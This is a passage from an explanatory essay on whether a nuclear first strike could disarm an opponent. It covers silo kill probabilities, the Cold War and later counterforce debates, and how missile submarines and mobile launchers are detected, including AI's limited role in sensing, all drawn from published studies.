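| 1 | 300 | 83% | 52 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 600 | 97% | 9 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 900 | 99.5% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

With two warheads per silo, the attacker is likely to destroy any given silo, but it has to destroy all 300, and on average nine survive. Each surviving missile might carry several warheads. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying every silo, the attacker would need six warheads per silo, or 1,800 in all, which is slightly more than the United States has deployed.

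Aiming many warheads at one target may not work. The blast, radiation and debris from the first explosion can destroy or deflect the warheads that follow, an effect known as fratricide. Attackers can reduce fratricide by timing the arrivals carefully, but that is hard to do for hundreds of silos at once.

### Errors that warheads share

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. A hidden fault in a fuze could affect every missile that carries it. An error in the map of the Earth's gravity field could push a whole salvo to one side of its targets. If the warheads in the example clustered around a point one lethal radius from the silo, K would fall from 0.94 to about 0.41, even though they landed as close to one another as before. Tests may not reveal a gravity-map error, because the United States test-fires its ICBMs from California towards the Marshall Islands, while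 a wartime flight to Russia would cross the Arctic.

Shared errors make the outcome more extreme in both directions. If all the warheads either worked perfectly or failed together, with a 97 per cent chance of working, the average number of surviving silos would still be nine, as in the table, but there would be a 97 per cent chance that none survived and a 3 per cent chance that all 300 did. A real attack would fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared failures, and the attacker would not know where. Adding warheads of the same type would do little about a fault they all share.

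These problems help explain why Leitenberg found enormous variation in the results when he surveyed more than 40 models of nuclear exchanges between the United States and the Soviet Union. No country had launched missiles on such a scale, so nobody knew how reliable and accurate they would be. He thought it very likely that most reported estimates of a Soviet attack greatly exaggerated American losses, because they ignored major uncertainties. He considered the success of an American strike equally uncertain.

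A secret American study in 1983 found, according to pimpale, that under generous assumptions the United States might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos with the MX, a new and very accurate ICBM. Even if each silo had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 25 per cent. Each MX carried up to ten warheads, so aiming two at every silo would have taken about 280 missiles, but the United States deployed only 50.

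American officials had the opposite fear at the time. By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet Union had enough accurate ICBM warheads to aim two at every American silo, while the United States could not do the same. Officials warned of a "window of vulnerability" that would stay open until new American missiles arrived later in the 1980s. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), supporters of the new missiles thought the Soviet Union might exploit the window by challenging the United States around the world, even without attacking.

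Paul Nitze, who had helped shape American nuclear policy since the 1940s, gave the best-known warning. He argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most American ICBMs with a small part of its own force and keep the rest aimed at American cities. An American president would then be afraid to retaliate, and knowledge of this would give Moscow leverage in a crisis. His opponents, including the physicist Richard Garwin and the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, doubted that the attack would work. They also thought Soviet leaders could never count on an American president holding back.

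In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft came closer to the critics' view, concluding that the vulnerability of one part of the nuclear force did not matter very much while the other parts remained safe. A calculation about silos alone therefore cannot show whether a first strike would disarm an opponent.

### What better accuracy changed

Lieber and Press (2006) revived the idea of a disarming strike after the Cold War, arguing in *The End of MAD?* that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy over Russia and China. American weapons had steadily improved, while Russia's force had shrunk and decayed. They tested the claim on Russia, the hardest case, with the kind of model analysts had used during the Cold War to show that a first strike would fail.

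In their simulated surprise attack, the United States had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range weapon. In a companion article in *Foreign Affairs*, they said the result still held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. These checks are useful, but they do not test the assumption that Russia would be taken by surprise.

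Safranchuk (2006) reports in *Beyond MAD* that Russian commentators thought Lieber and Press's argument illogical, its methods questionable and its publication irresponsible. Lieber and Press later changed one part of their claim, writing in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that Washington was deliberately seeking "strategic primacy", the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces by any means, including missile defence, cyberattack and anti-submarine warfare as well as nuclear strikes.

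Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, extended the argument to nuclear arsenals in general. Their Belfer Center summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. In the formula, this means that the ratio of LR to CEP rose about fivefold. They use 200 silos as an example of a large arsenal that a plausible strike could eliminate. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, firing two at each silo would have left about 166 silos intact in 1985, compared with about two in 2017.

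During most of the Cold War, submarine-launched missiles could destroy cities and airfields but were too inaccurate to threaten many silos. They can now attack silos too, and if launched near the enemy's coast, they can arrive sooner than an ICBM.

A better fuze accounts for part of the improvement. A warhead that flies slightly too far may pass close above the silo and explode too far beyond it to destroy it. Postol (2017) explains that the fuze on the W76-1, an upgraded American submarine warhead, detonates an overshooting warhead while it is still above the target. More warheads therefore explode close enough to destroy the silo, although the missile is no more accurate. The upgrade greatly increased the number of American submarine warheads that could threaten silos.

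Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads, which could kill far fewer people. Most deaths from an attack on silos would come from fallout, which is worst when an explosion is low enough to suck up soil. pimpale cites a 1986 study of a Soviet attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads exploding at ground level. It estimated 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the blasts and between 2.2 and 14.9 million from fallout. An accurate attacker could use a much smaller warhead and explode it higher up, which Lieber and Press argue would produce virtually no fallout.

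The same essay uses figures from their 2017 article to show how small the warheads could be. A 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo with a CEP of 50 metres, and a 0.3-kiloton warhead could do so with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres. Some short- and medium-range missiles already achieve 50 metres, but no ICBM does, so an attacker could not yet carry out such a strike at intercontinental range with ballistic missiles. The essay estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people. A death toll that low would remove one of the reasons leaders have never attempted a first strike, but it would not make the strike more likely to succeed.

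Some critics say nuclear warheads are no longer needed to destroy silos, because conventional weapons are now accurate enough to hit them directly. Lieber and Press reply that the largest American conventional bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, and the smallest American nuclear weapon with about 300 tons. Because the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of explosive force, the nuclear weapon destroys things about four times as far away. The larger radius matters when jamming or bad weather reduces accuracy and the attacker must destroy nearly every target. This advantage may be shrinking, however. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* (2022) projects that silos will become more vulnerable to precise conventional weapons over the medium term.

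The dispute continued in *International Security*, which published both articles. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) contains separate responses to the 2017 article from Ryan Snyder and Pelopidas, and a reply by Lieber and Press. Pelopidas stresses the role of luck in avoiding nuclear war.

Lieber and Press's 2006 forecast has held up less well than the analysis of accuracy. It described Chinese modernisation as "glacial" and predicted that the balance would keep moving in America's favour. But in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), they wrote that China was on course to double its deployed force from about 350 to 700 warheads within a few years. They had always accepted that a determined state could make its forces much harder to destroy, given enough time.

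### Surprise attack and an alerted force

In peacetime, an attacker can list the locations of most of a country's nuclear weapons in advance, including those on mobile launchers in their garrisons and on the many submarines in port. The main exceptions are the weapons on submarines at sea. If the defender raises its alert level, its mobile launchers leave their garrisons, more submarines sail and its bombers disperse.

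If Russia sent out all 198 of its mobile ICBM launchers, an attacker would face more moving targets than silos. Even if the attacker found and destroyed 95 per cent of the launchers, about ten would survive. This is why Lieber and Press's 2006 result depended so heavily on surprise. They thought that a surprise attack on Russia at peacetime alert had a reasonable chance of success, but that an attack on an alerted force would probably fail.

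A first strike is most likely to disarm an opponent when there is the least reason to launch one. A crisis can make attacking first look worthwhile because each side fears the other will strike, but it also gives the opponent a reason to disperse its forces, which lowers the chance of disarming it.

An attacker could still have both motive and opportunity if the target government missed the signs of danger, or kept its launchers in garrison because it feared that moving them would look like preparation for war. But the attacker may give away its plans if it sends extra submarines to sea or puts its bombers on alert, so it may have to rely on forces already in position, which limits how many warheads it can aim at each silo.

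Surprise also matters in an attack on silos, because if the defender launched its missiles on warning, the attacker would hit empty silos. The calculations above all assume that the defender does not launch on warning.

### China's uncertain retaliation

For decades, China's nuclear force looked easy to destroy. In a 2006 article, Lieber and Press counted only 18 Chinese missiles that could reach the continental United States. But an attacker with a 97 per cent chance of destroying each missile would have had only a 58 per cent chance of destroying all 18.

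In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear strategy, argues that China relied on "first-strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker cannot be confident of a completely successful strike. The defender needs only to leave the attacker with enough doubt, even if it is not sure that it could retaliate. Wu uses the Soviet threats of 1969 to show that a very small force may not create enough doubt. In his account, the United States and the Soviet Union began to believe that China had some ability to retaliate only after it deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile, in the 1970s.

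*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified exchange model to test whether a first strike could have disarmed China, with hypothetical attacks by the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, and concluded that its standard for effective deterrence was very low. In a 2019 summary of the work for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, he attributed this to China's nuclear philosophy, explaining that Chinese leaders put political control over their weapons ahead of survivability and trusted in the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

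The model supports the claim that China's force was vulnerable better than it supports the explanation. China was poor for much of this period and its missile technology was well behind, so its leaders may have accepted a weak deterrent because they could not quickly build a stronger one. Their recent build-up suggests that they are no longer content with so much uncertainty, although they may have other reasons, such as seeking status or wanting more options in a war over Taiwan.

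Wu also judged it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level, given China's money and technical skill, and events since then have supported him. *Wargame Report* (Prawdzik, 2023) describes two wargames about Taiwan that the think tank CNAS ran in 2022. In these games, a larger and more varied arsenal made China's second-strike capability more survivable and gave the Chinese teams more ways to threaten limited nuclear use. Wargames show how their players reasoned, so they are weak evidence about how many missiles would survive.

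### How few surviving warheads still deter

The calculation can estimate how many weapons would survive a first strike, but not how many are enough to deter one. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined what he called assured destruction as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after a Soviet surprise attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* explains that McNamara and his staff based these numbers on arbitrary assumptions, partly because they needed an answer to the military's requests for more weapons. They used the standard to limit spending as much as to estimate what would deter Soviet leaders.

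Advocates of minimum deterrence think a much smaller surviving force is enough to deter an attack. The political scientist Tom Sauer, writing in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), argues that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough. He could hardly imagine a dispute important enough for the United States to accept the certain loss of a major city. He sees little difference between one surviving warhead and a hundred, so he thinks American primacy would change little. Another contributor, Jeffrey Lantis, points out that the United States already had primacy over North Korea, Iran and Iraq and had gained little leverage from it.

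Sauer's condition that the weapon must be invulnerable is harder to meet than it sounds, because a missile that survives must still complete Wohlstetter's other three steps: receiving an order, reaching enemy territory and getting through the defences. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, the missile gets through about half the time. If nine missiles survive and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is more than 99 per cent. A government that wants to be nearly certain of retaliating with one warhead therefore needs several surviving missiles.

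The Cuban missile crisis is some evidence for a low threshold. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's estimate that the Soviet Union had only 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons in 1962, while the United States had about 2,000. Kennedy still went to great lengths to avoid a war. But the Soviet Union could also have destroyed much of Western Europe with shorter-range weapons, so the strategic weapons were not all that deterred him. Leitenberg also found strong evidence in declassified records that American commanders intended to strike Soviet nuclear forces first if they thought war was coming. It is unknown whether civilian leaders would have given the order.

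A government can also value a strike that falls short of disarming its opponent. Glaser and Fetter (2016) define damage limitation as the ability to meaningfully reduce the harm China could do to the United States in an all-out retaliatory attack. Cutting the number of warheads that land from 200 to 20 would save millions of lives, but 20 nuclear explosions would still be one of the worst disasters in history. Very few aims could justify starting such a war, though a president convinced that all 200 warheads were about to be launched anyway might still choose to strike first.

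## Finding missile submarines at sea

An attacker knows where every silo is and only has to hit it. One torpedo can sink a submarine on patrol, but the attacker has to find it first. Until it can do that, it cannot disarm the United States, Britain or France, which keep most or all of their deployed warheads on submarines.

### Why the sea hides submarines

Seawater conducts electricity and quickly absorbs radio waves, so radar cannot detect a submerged submarine. Even very low-frequency radio reaches only tens of metres down. Light reaches a little deeper, but sunlight fades almost completely within about 200 metres. Sound travels much further, and navies have relied on it to find submarines since the First World War, as Barclay (2024) explains in *Passive Acoustic Sensing of the Ocean*. Low-frequency sound travels furthest. In the deep ocean, temperature and pressure create a layer that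 bends sound back towards its own centre, and a low-frequency noise in this "deep sound channel" can cross an ocean.

A submarine makes noise with its pumps, turbines and propeller, but ships, waves, rain and animals make noise too. A sonar detects the submarine only if the signal stands out enough from this background. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, and the greatest detection range is

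R = √(S / (N × T))

Here S is the strength of the submarine's sound, N is the background noise and T is the signal-to-noise ratio the software needs to detect the submarine. Making a submarine 100 times quieter cuts the detection range to a tenth. Software that can detect a signal half as strong extends the range by only about 40 per cent, though the gain can be larger where the surface and seabed trap the sound.

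Local conditions can matter more than either. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by a further factor of 100 to 1,000. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming seas will change how sound travels, and so how well submarines can hide.

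### Four tasks for every submarine

In a first strike, the attacker must detect a submarine, identify it as a missile submarine, track it until the moment of attack, and destroy it. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, the attacker has an 81 per cent chance of sinking a given submarine. With ten submarines at sea, the chance of sinking them all is about 13 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.

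The attacks must also happen at about the same time, because the loss of one submarine would warn the others and their government. Old detections are of little use because submarines keep moving. A submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 300 square kilometres one hour after it was last detected, and more than 11,000 square kilometres after six hours.

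Searching a large area also produces false alarms. If a sensor network checks for submarines a million times an hour and gives a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks, it will report 100 false contacts an hour. Operators can make it less sensitive, but then it will miss submarines that give only a faint signal. Tracking software can make the problem worse by joining several false contacts into a convincing path for a submarine that does not exist. AI can make better use of the data, but it cannot reduce the ocean's background noise. According to Stefanick, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become too dense.

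### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

The US Navy once did much of this without AI. In 1951 it laid the first part of its Sound Surveillance System, SOSUS, off the Bahamas, and extended the system along both American coasts during the 1950s. SOSUS consisted of underwater microphones strung along cables in the deep sound channel, according to a history by Owen Coté of MIT that the U.S. Naval Institute quotes.

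The Diplomat's *Why China's SSBN Force Will Fall Short for the Foreseeable Future* (2019), which summarises later work by Coté, reports that the Navy then discovered that sonar could also detect its own new missile submarines from far away. The Navy made these submarines quieter and expanded its listening network to track Soviet ones.

SOSUS gave only a rough position, so an attack submarine (a nuclear-powered submarine built to hunt ships and other submarines) then had to close in and follow the target. Passive sonar, which only listens, shows the direction of a sound but not its distance. The follower had to keep manoeuvring to work out the distance, so it needed to be faster and quieter than its target, as American attack submarines usually were.

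Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled of Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, argues that American intelligence was much better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars had assumed. Nobody tested this in a war, and commanders may overrate their own success. But the Soviet Navy took the danger seriously enough to reorganise in response.

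From the 1970s, new Soviet missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. The Soviet Navy kept many of its missile submarines there, in areas that became known as bastions, and guarded them with ships, aircraft and attack submarines. It also built quieter submarines, helped by John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold secrets to Moscow until 1985. These measures were very expensive and occupied much of the fleet. The United States responded in 1986 with a public strategy of sending attack submarines into the bastions.

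Doing this again would be harder. Stefanick counts 96 American attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage in quietness over Russia or to gain one over China.

### Sonar and AI

Passive sonar is still the main threat to missile submarines. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese naval study's estimates of how far away American sonars could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako Island. The ranges below combine listening for a submarine's overall noise with listening for steady tones from its machinery.

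| Sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| SOSUS array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so even a large array on the seabed could not reliably cover it alone. Detection ranges are even shorter for the quietest submarines. In 2009 the British missile submarine HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic.

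AI can learn from recordings to distinguish a submarine from a fishing boat or a whale. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the technologies that analysts most often cite as threats to submarines and found that only AI processing of passive sonar could improve detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In his earlier MIT seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he based his judgement about AI on unclassified research, so a navy with a large secret library of submarine recordings might get better results.

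Even so, by the formula for R, the software would have to recognise a signal 100 times weaker to extend a range of 10 kilometres to 100. Stefanick notes that published neural networks still perform worse as the signal weakens, and that the best results come from combining them with models of ocean physics. Software can also find weaker signals by combining raw recordings from many sensors, but this requires moving large amounts of data. A cable can carry that data, but drones that communicate by sound can send far less, and their transmissions may reveal them.

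Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes almost no noise. The range again depends on the water. Stefanick gives 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one high-frequency sonar in the Yellow Sea, though lower frequencies can reach further. AI could help separate a submarine's echo from those of rocks and fish. But a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives it time to leave. Navies can place silent receivers away from the transmitter, so the submarine's crew does not know which areas to avoid. This works best in waters the searching navy controls.

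### Magnetic, radar and laser sensing

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Ordinary detectors can measure this only within about a kilometre, so aircraft have to fly low over the submarine. Quantum magnetometers use the behaviour of atoms to measure much smaller changes, and some proponents claim a range of 6 kilometres.

A submarine's magnetic distortion weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive therefore has only slightly more than twice the range, as Coy (2025) explains in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*. Extending the range from 1 kilometre to 6 would take a 216-fold improvement in sensitivity. AI could help filter out natural magnetic changes, which often limit these detectors more than their sensitivity does. Chinese researchers have tested a quantum magnetometer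 carried by a drone, but Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, thinks that finding submarines this way would need a huge network of sensors even in an area such as the Taiwan Strait.

Radar satellites look for a different sign, the wake of a moving submarine. Turbulence and internal waves in the wake can slightly change the pattern of waves at the surface, an effect the United States and the Soviet Union both began studying in the 1970s. Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites show that radar can detect such a wake under good conditions, but that the chance drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. AI could search the images for faint patterns, but ships and natural currents also leave patterns, so a more sensitive program would raise more false alarms.

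Lidar measures laser light reflected from objects under the water. *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer* gives its maximum depth as about 200 metres and mentions projections of 500 metres. Clouds block the light, and they cover 50 to 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

Power also limits satellite searches. Stefanick supposes that a satellite moving at 7,000 metres a second must hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three laser pulses of one joule each. That takes about 2,000 pulses a second, or 2 kilowatts of laser power, to search a single narrow track. Searching a strip 10 kilometres wide in tracks 10 metres apart would take a thousand times as much power, about 2 megawatts. AI might recognise a submarine from fewer or weaker pulses, but could not recover light that the water or clouds had absorbed.

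### Underwater drones and the size of the ocean

Drones could carry sensors closer to submarines, so the sensors' short range would matter less. Horowitz lists the US Navy's Orca, which is 26 metres long and has a range of 12,000 kilometres, and a Chinese design of about 40 metres with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. But drones need power to keep up with a submarine. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a smaller drone with an advanced hydrogen-oxygen power system. The drone could travel for about 30 hours at 19 kilometres an hour, or 12 days at half that speed, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines give drones more range but make them easier to hear, and a quiet nuclear-powered drone would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

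A single drone therefore could not follow a submarine for a whole patrol. It would have to hand over to another drone nearby, and the attacker could not know in advance where that would happen. Stefanick estimates how many drones this would take in a patrol area, A, of 10 million square kilometres. He assumes that drones can call one another from 10 kilometres away and spaces them at that distance, s. The number needed is

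N = A / s² = 10,000,000 / 100 = 100,000

The fleet would need 300,000 drones to keep 100,000 on station if the rest were travelling or under repair. Spacing the drones 30 kilometres apart would reduce the number needed on station to about 11,000, but the submarine could probably hear even a call that carries 10 kilometres. AI might make drones far cheaper to build, but that would not let them communicate quietly over longer distances.

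Sensors on the seabed avoid the problem of endurance. Submarine Matters (2019), a blog, quotes Coté's description of arrays of upward-facing acoustic sensors on the deep seabed. Each sensor covers a circle about 20 miles wide at the surface and can detect even very quiet submarines passing above it. Covering 10 million square kilometres with overlapping circles of this size would take about 15,000 sensors and 400,000 kilometres of cable. Coté thinks such arrays are useful in straits but cannot cover whole oceans. The submarines' owner would also have years to notice the construction and prepare to cut the cables.

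Attack submarines would need a long time to do the same job. In another of Stefanick's examples, ten of them hunt five missile submarines, each known to be somewhere within an area of 600,000 square kilometres. Each attack submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, with no false alarms. Two attack submarines search each area at a combined 400 square kilometres an hour and take 63 days to cover it.

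A missile submarine keeps moving and may enter water that searchers have already covered. A random search would need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine. The chance of finding all five would be only about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. If AI doubled the detection range, the search would take 90 days, which is still far too slow for a surprise attack. A navy planning a first strike would have to follow the submarines from port in peacetime, as the US Navy did in the Cold War.

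### Why forecasts of a transparent ocean disagree

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), from the Australian National University, is the best-known forecast that submarines will lose their protection. It puts the chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80 per cent, or 88 per cent if submarines make no progress in avoiding detection. It concludes that the task of hiding submarines "may be insuperable".

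They reached these numbers by asking experts at a workshop how likely progress was in fields such as batteries, computing and underwater communication, and how strongly each would affect the others. They then added evidence from 16 publications and used software to combine the judgements. The calculation does not include detection ranges or numbers of sensors. Some of the evidence is also only distantly related to submarine detection. For example, the judgement that new sensors are "very likely" to detect quiet submarines rests partly on a study that used DNA in seawater to find sharks. A single think-tank report supplies evidence on eight of the ten issues in the model, so the judgements are less independent than they look.

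In *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, Baker (2024) argues that American leaders must prepare for a time when sensors are everywhere and their missile submarines are vulnerable. Coté (2019) thinks such fears recur with each generation of technology and are unfounded "at least from a US perspective". Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

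Part of the disagreement is about what transparency means. Bradbury and colleagues define a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect large objects such as submarines. Stefanick asks whether an attacker could track a whole fleet throughout a crisis while the defender used decoys and jamming. An ocean could be transparent by the first definition even if an attacker could not track the whole fleet under those conditions.

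Stefanick and Sanchez start from known physical effects and ask how far better equipment could exploit them. Bradbury and colleagues instead argue that nobody in the 2020s can predict which sensors will exist in the 2050s, and they assume that broad progress will produce something that works. Sanchez's approach could miss a new detection method, but Bradbury and colleagues give no reason to think that one exists. They also count better hiding as one factor against many improvements in detection, while Stefanick thinks the same improvements will help defenders more.

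The sceptics have the better case for known technologies, because their estimates can be checked against measured ranges. But the sceptics are not fully independent of one another, because Stefanick thanks Coté for comments, and Sanchez and Coté both worked at MIT. Their forecasts would be less reliable if AI compressed decades of research into a few years.

### Whose submarines are hardest to find

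The answer also depends on whose submarines an attacker is looking for.

| State | Noise | Usual patrol waters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably the quietest | Open Atlantic and Pacific | Leaving port |
| Britain | Very quiet, but few public data | Atlantic | Usually one submarine at sea |
| Russia | New Borei class close to American levels | Barents and Kara Seas, Sea of Okhotsk | American and allied forces near its bases |
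| China | Louder, but improving | South China and Yellow Seas | Narrow exits to the Pacific |

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. In Stefanick's example, searching areas ten times as large would take ten times as long, or about five years. British submarines can also hide in the open Atlantic, but they all leave from one base in Scotland, and normally only one is on patrol. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of tracking and sinking any one submarine would therefore have the same chance of destroying Britain's entire nuclear force at sea. The chance of sinking eight American submarines would be one in 100 million if each attempt were independent. But a new sensor that worked against one would probably work against the others, so the true figure would be higher.

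The vulnerability of China's missile submarines is the most disputed. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated its Jin-class missile submarines as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* argues that the Jin-class submarines would be at risk of destruction in a nuclear war with the United States. But James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

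The Strategist's *Undersea sensors* quotes a 2023 article in which a group of Chinese specialists say that Chinese submarines have a fairly high probability of being detected near the island chain from Japan to the Philippines. But they also think that China could locate and remove parts of the American sensor network. The Maritime Executive's *China is Preparing to Counter U.S. Submarine Surveillance System* reports their view that the United States lacks the forces to watch all of these waters all the time.

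China's next missile submarine, the Type 096, should be harder to find. In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026) writes that it could be as quiet as an improved Akula and become China's first truly survivable missile submarine. Bloomberg Government's *China Boosts Output of Advanced Nuclear-Armed Subs, US Navy Says* (2026) reports that the US Navy's intelligence director expects it to enter service between the late 2020s and the 2030s and to be able to hit large parts of the United States from Chinese waters. It would then not need to pass the sensors in the straits.

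### Decoys, escorts and protected waters

China and Russia can make up for noisier submarines by making their home waters dangerous to enter. Both are installing seabed sensors and have large stocks of naval mines. Their aircraft and surface ships can use active sonar freely there, while an American attack submarine has to stay silent. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead the follower past friendly sensors, a Cold War practice known as delousing.

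An intruder looking for missile submarines risks discovery for as long as it searches. If the defender's sensors detect intruders at three times the rate at which intruders find missile submarines, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of making the first detection, and adding sensors raises that chance.

Decoys lengthen the search. Russia's Surrogat drone has an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres, and its designers say it can imitate a submarine and leave a false trail. Playing a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker may be enough to fool a listener, because shallow water removes many of the high-frequency details that would expose a fake. AI could generate more varied deceptions. It could also improve submarine detection more for the defender than for the intruder, since fixed sensors can collect years of recordings of local noise for training.

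China is trying to use AI to connect seabed sensors, buoys, aircraft, ships and satellites in a programme called Transparent Ocean. Horowitz says the system is still in development and thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes a fully transparent ocean unlikely. Erickson finds that China's ability to hunt submarines is improving near its coast but remains much weaker in distant waters. The network could therefore help protect Chinese missile submarines long before it threatened American ones in the open Pacific.

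Following China's missile submarines would also occupy American attack submarines that the US Navy would need in a war over Taiwan to sink Chinese ships and protect its own carriers. Even if the Navy left the missile submarines alone, it might hunt Chinese attack submarines in the same waters, and Beijing could mistake that for the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

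## Finding missile launchers on land

A searcher has many more ways to look for a mobile launcher than for a submarine, because light and radio waves travel much further through air than through seawater. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that new technology, including AI, gives the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces. Two air campaigns against Iran have since tested how well modern militaries can find launchers.

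### Satellites, drones and radio signals

Optical satellites take very sharp pictures, but only by day and through fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that over land such satellites can see the ground about 30 per cent of the time. Using a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that all four would have been visible at once less than 1 per cent of the time. An attacker that wants to locate a whole force at once therefore needs other sensors.

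Radar works at night and through cloud. In one mode, a radar satellite combines the echoes it collects along its path into a detailed image, which can show parked vehicles. In another, it detects moving vehicles by the slight shift their motion causes in the echo's frequency. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a much larger shift, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. When a launcher stops, the second mode can no longer detect it, and the searcher has to find it among other parked vehicles.

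Satellites can also locate a radio transmitter by comparing the signals they each receive, though a launcher's crew can stay silent or use a landline. Drones can circle over one place for hours and follow a vehicle when it moves. But they cannot fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and air defences can shoot them down in a war.

### How far a launcher can travel

If a launcher can move in any direction at speed v, then after time t it may be anywhere within a circle of area

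A = π(vt)²

If the launcher travels at 50 kilometres an hour, the circle it could be in covers about 630 square kilometres after 17 minutes and 7,850 after an hour. An attacker could try to destroy everything inside the circle. The table shows how many nuclear warheads this would take if each one destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, ignoring any overlap between the explosions.

| Time since last seen | Area if the launcher can go anywhere | Warheads needed | Length of road if it must stay on one road | Warheads needed |
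|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 630 sq km | 13 | 28 km | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 1,960 sq km | 39 | 50 km | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 7,850 sq km | 156 | 100 km | 13 |

Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or drive off them. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, so the 30-minute row is a reasonable guide even if the attacker can see the launcher when firing. Using 39 warheads on each of Russia's 198 mobile ICBM launchers would take about 7,700, more than four times as many as the United States has deployed. Using seven on each would take about 1,400, which the United States does have.

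The road network strongly affects the size of the area that must be searched. Roads bend, and if a launcher drives 50 kilometres but ends up only 35 kilometres from where it started, the area falls by about half. Rivers, steep slopes and soft ground reduce it further. But mountains and forests also block a satellite's view, so the terrain that confines a launcher may help to hide it.

The attacker also has to account for the time since a sensor last saw the launcher. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat imaging satellites, which together pass over a given place about six times a day. In the four hours between passes, a launcher could drive 200 kilometres.

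An attacker could shrink the circle by sending new coordinates to a missile in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. American ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch.

### The price of constant radar coverage

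In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 military radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report that the fleet would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area in enough detail only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, with an average delay of seven minutes. Raising coverage to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion.

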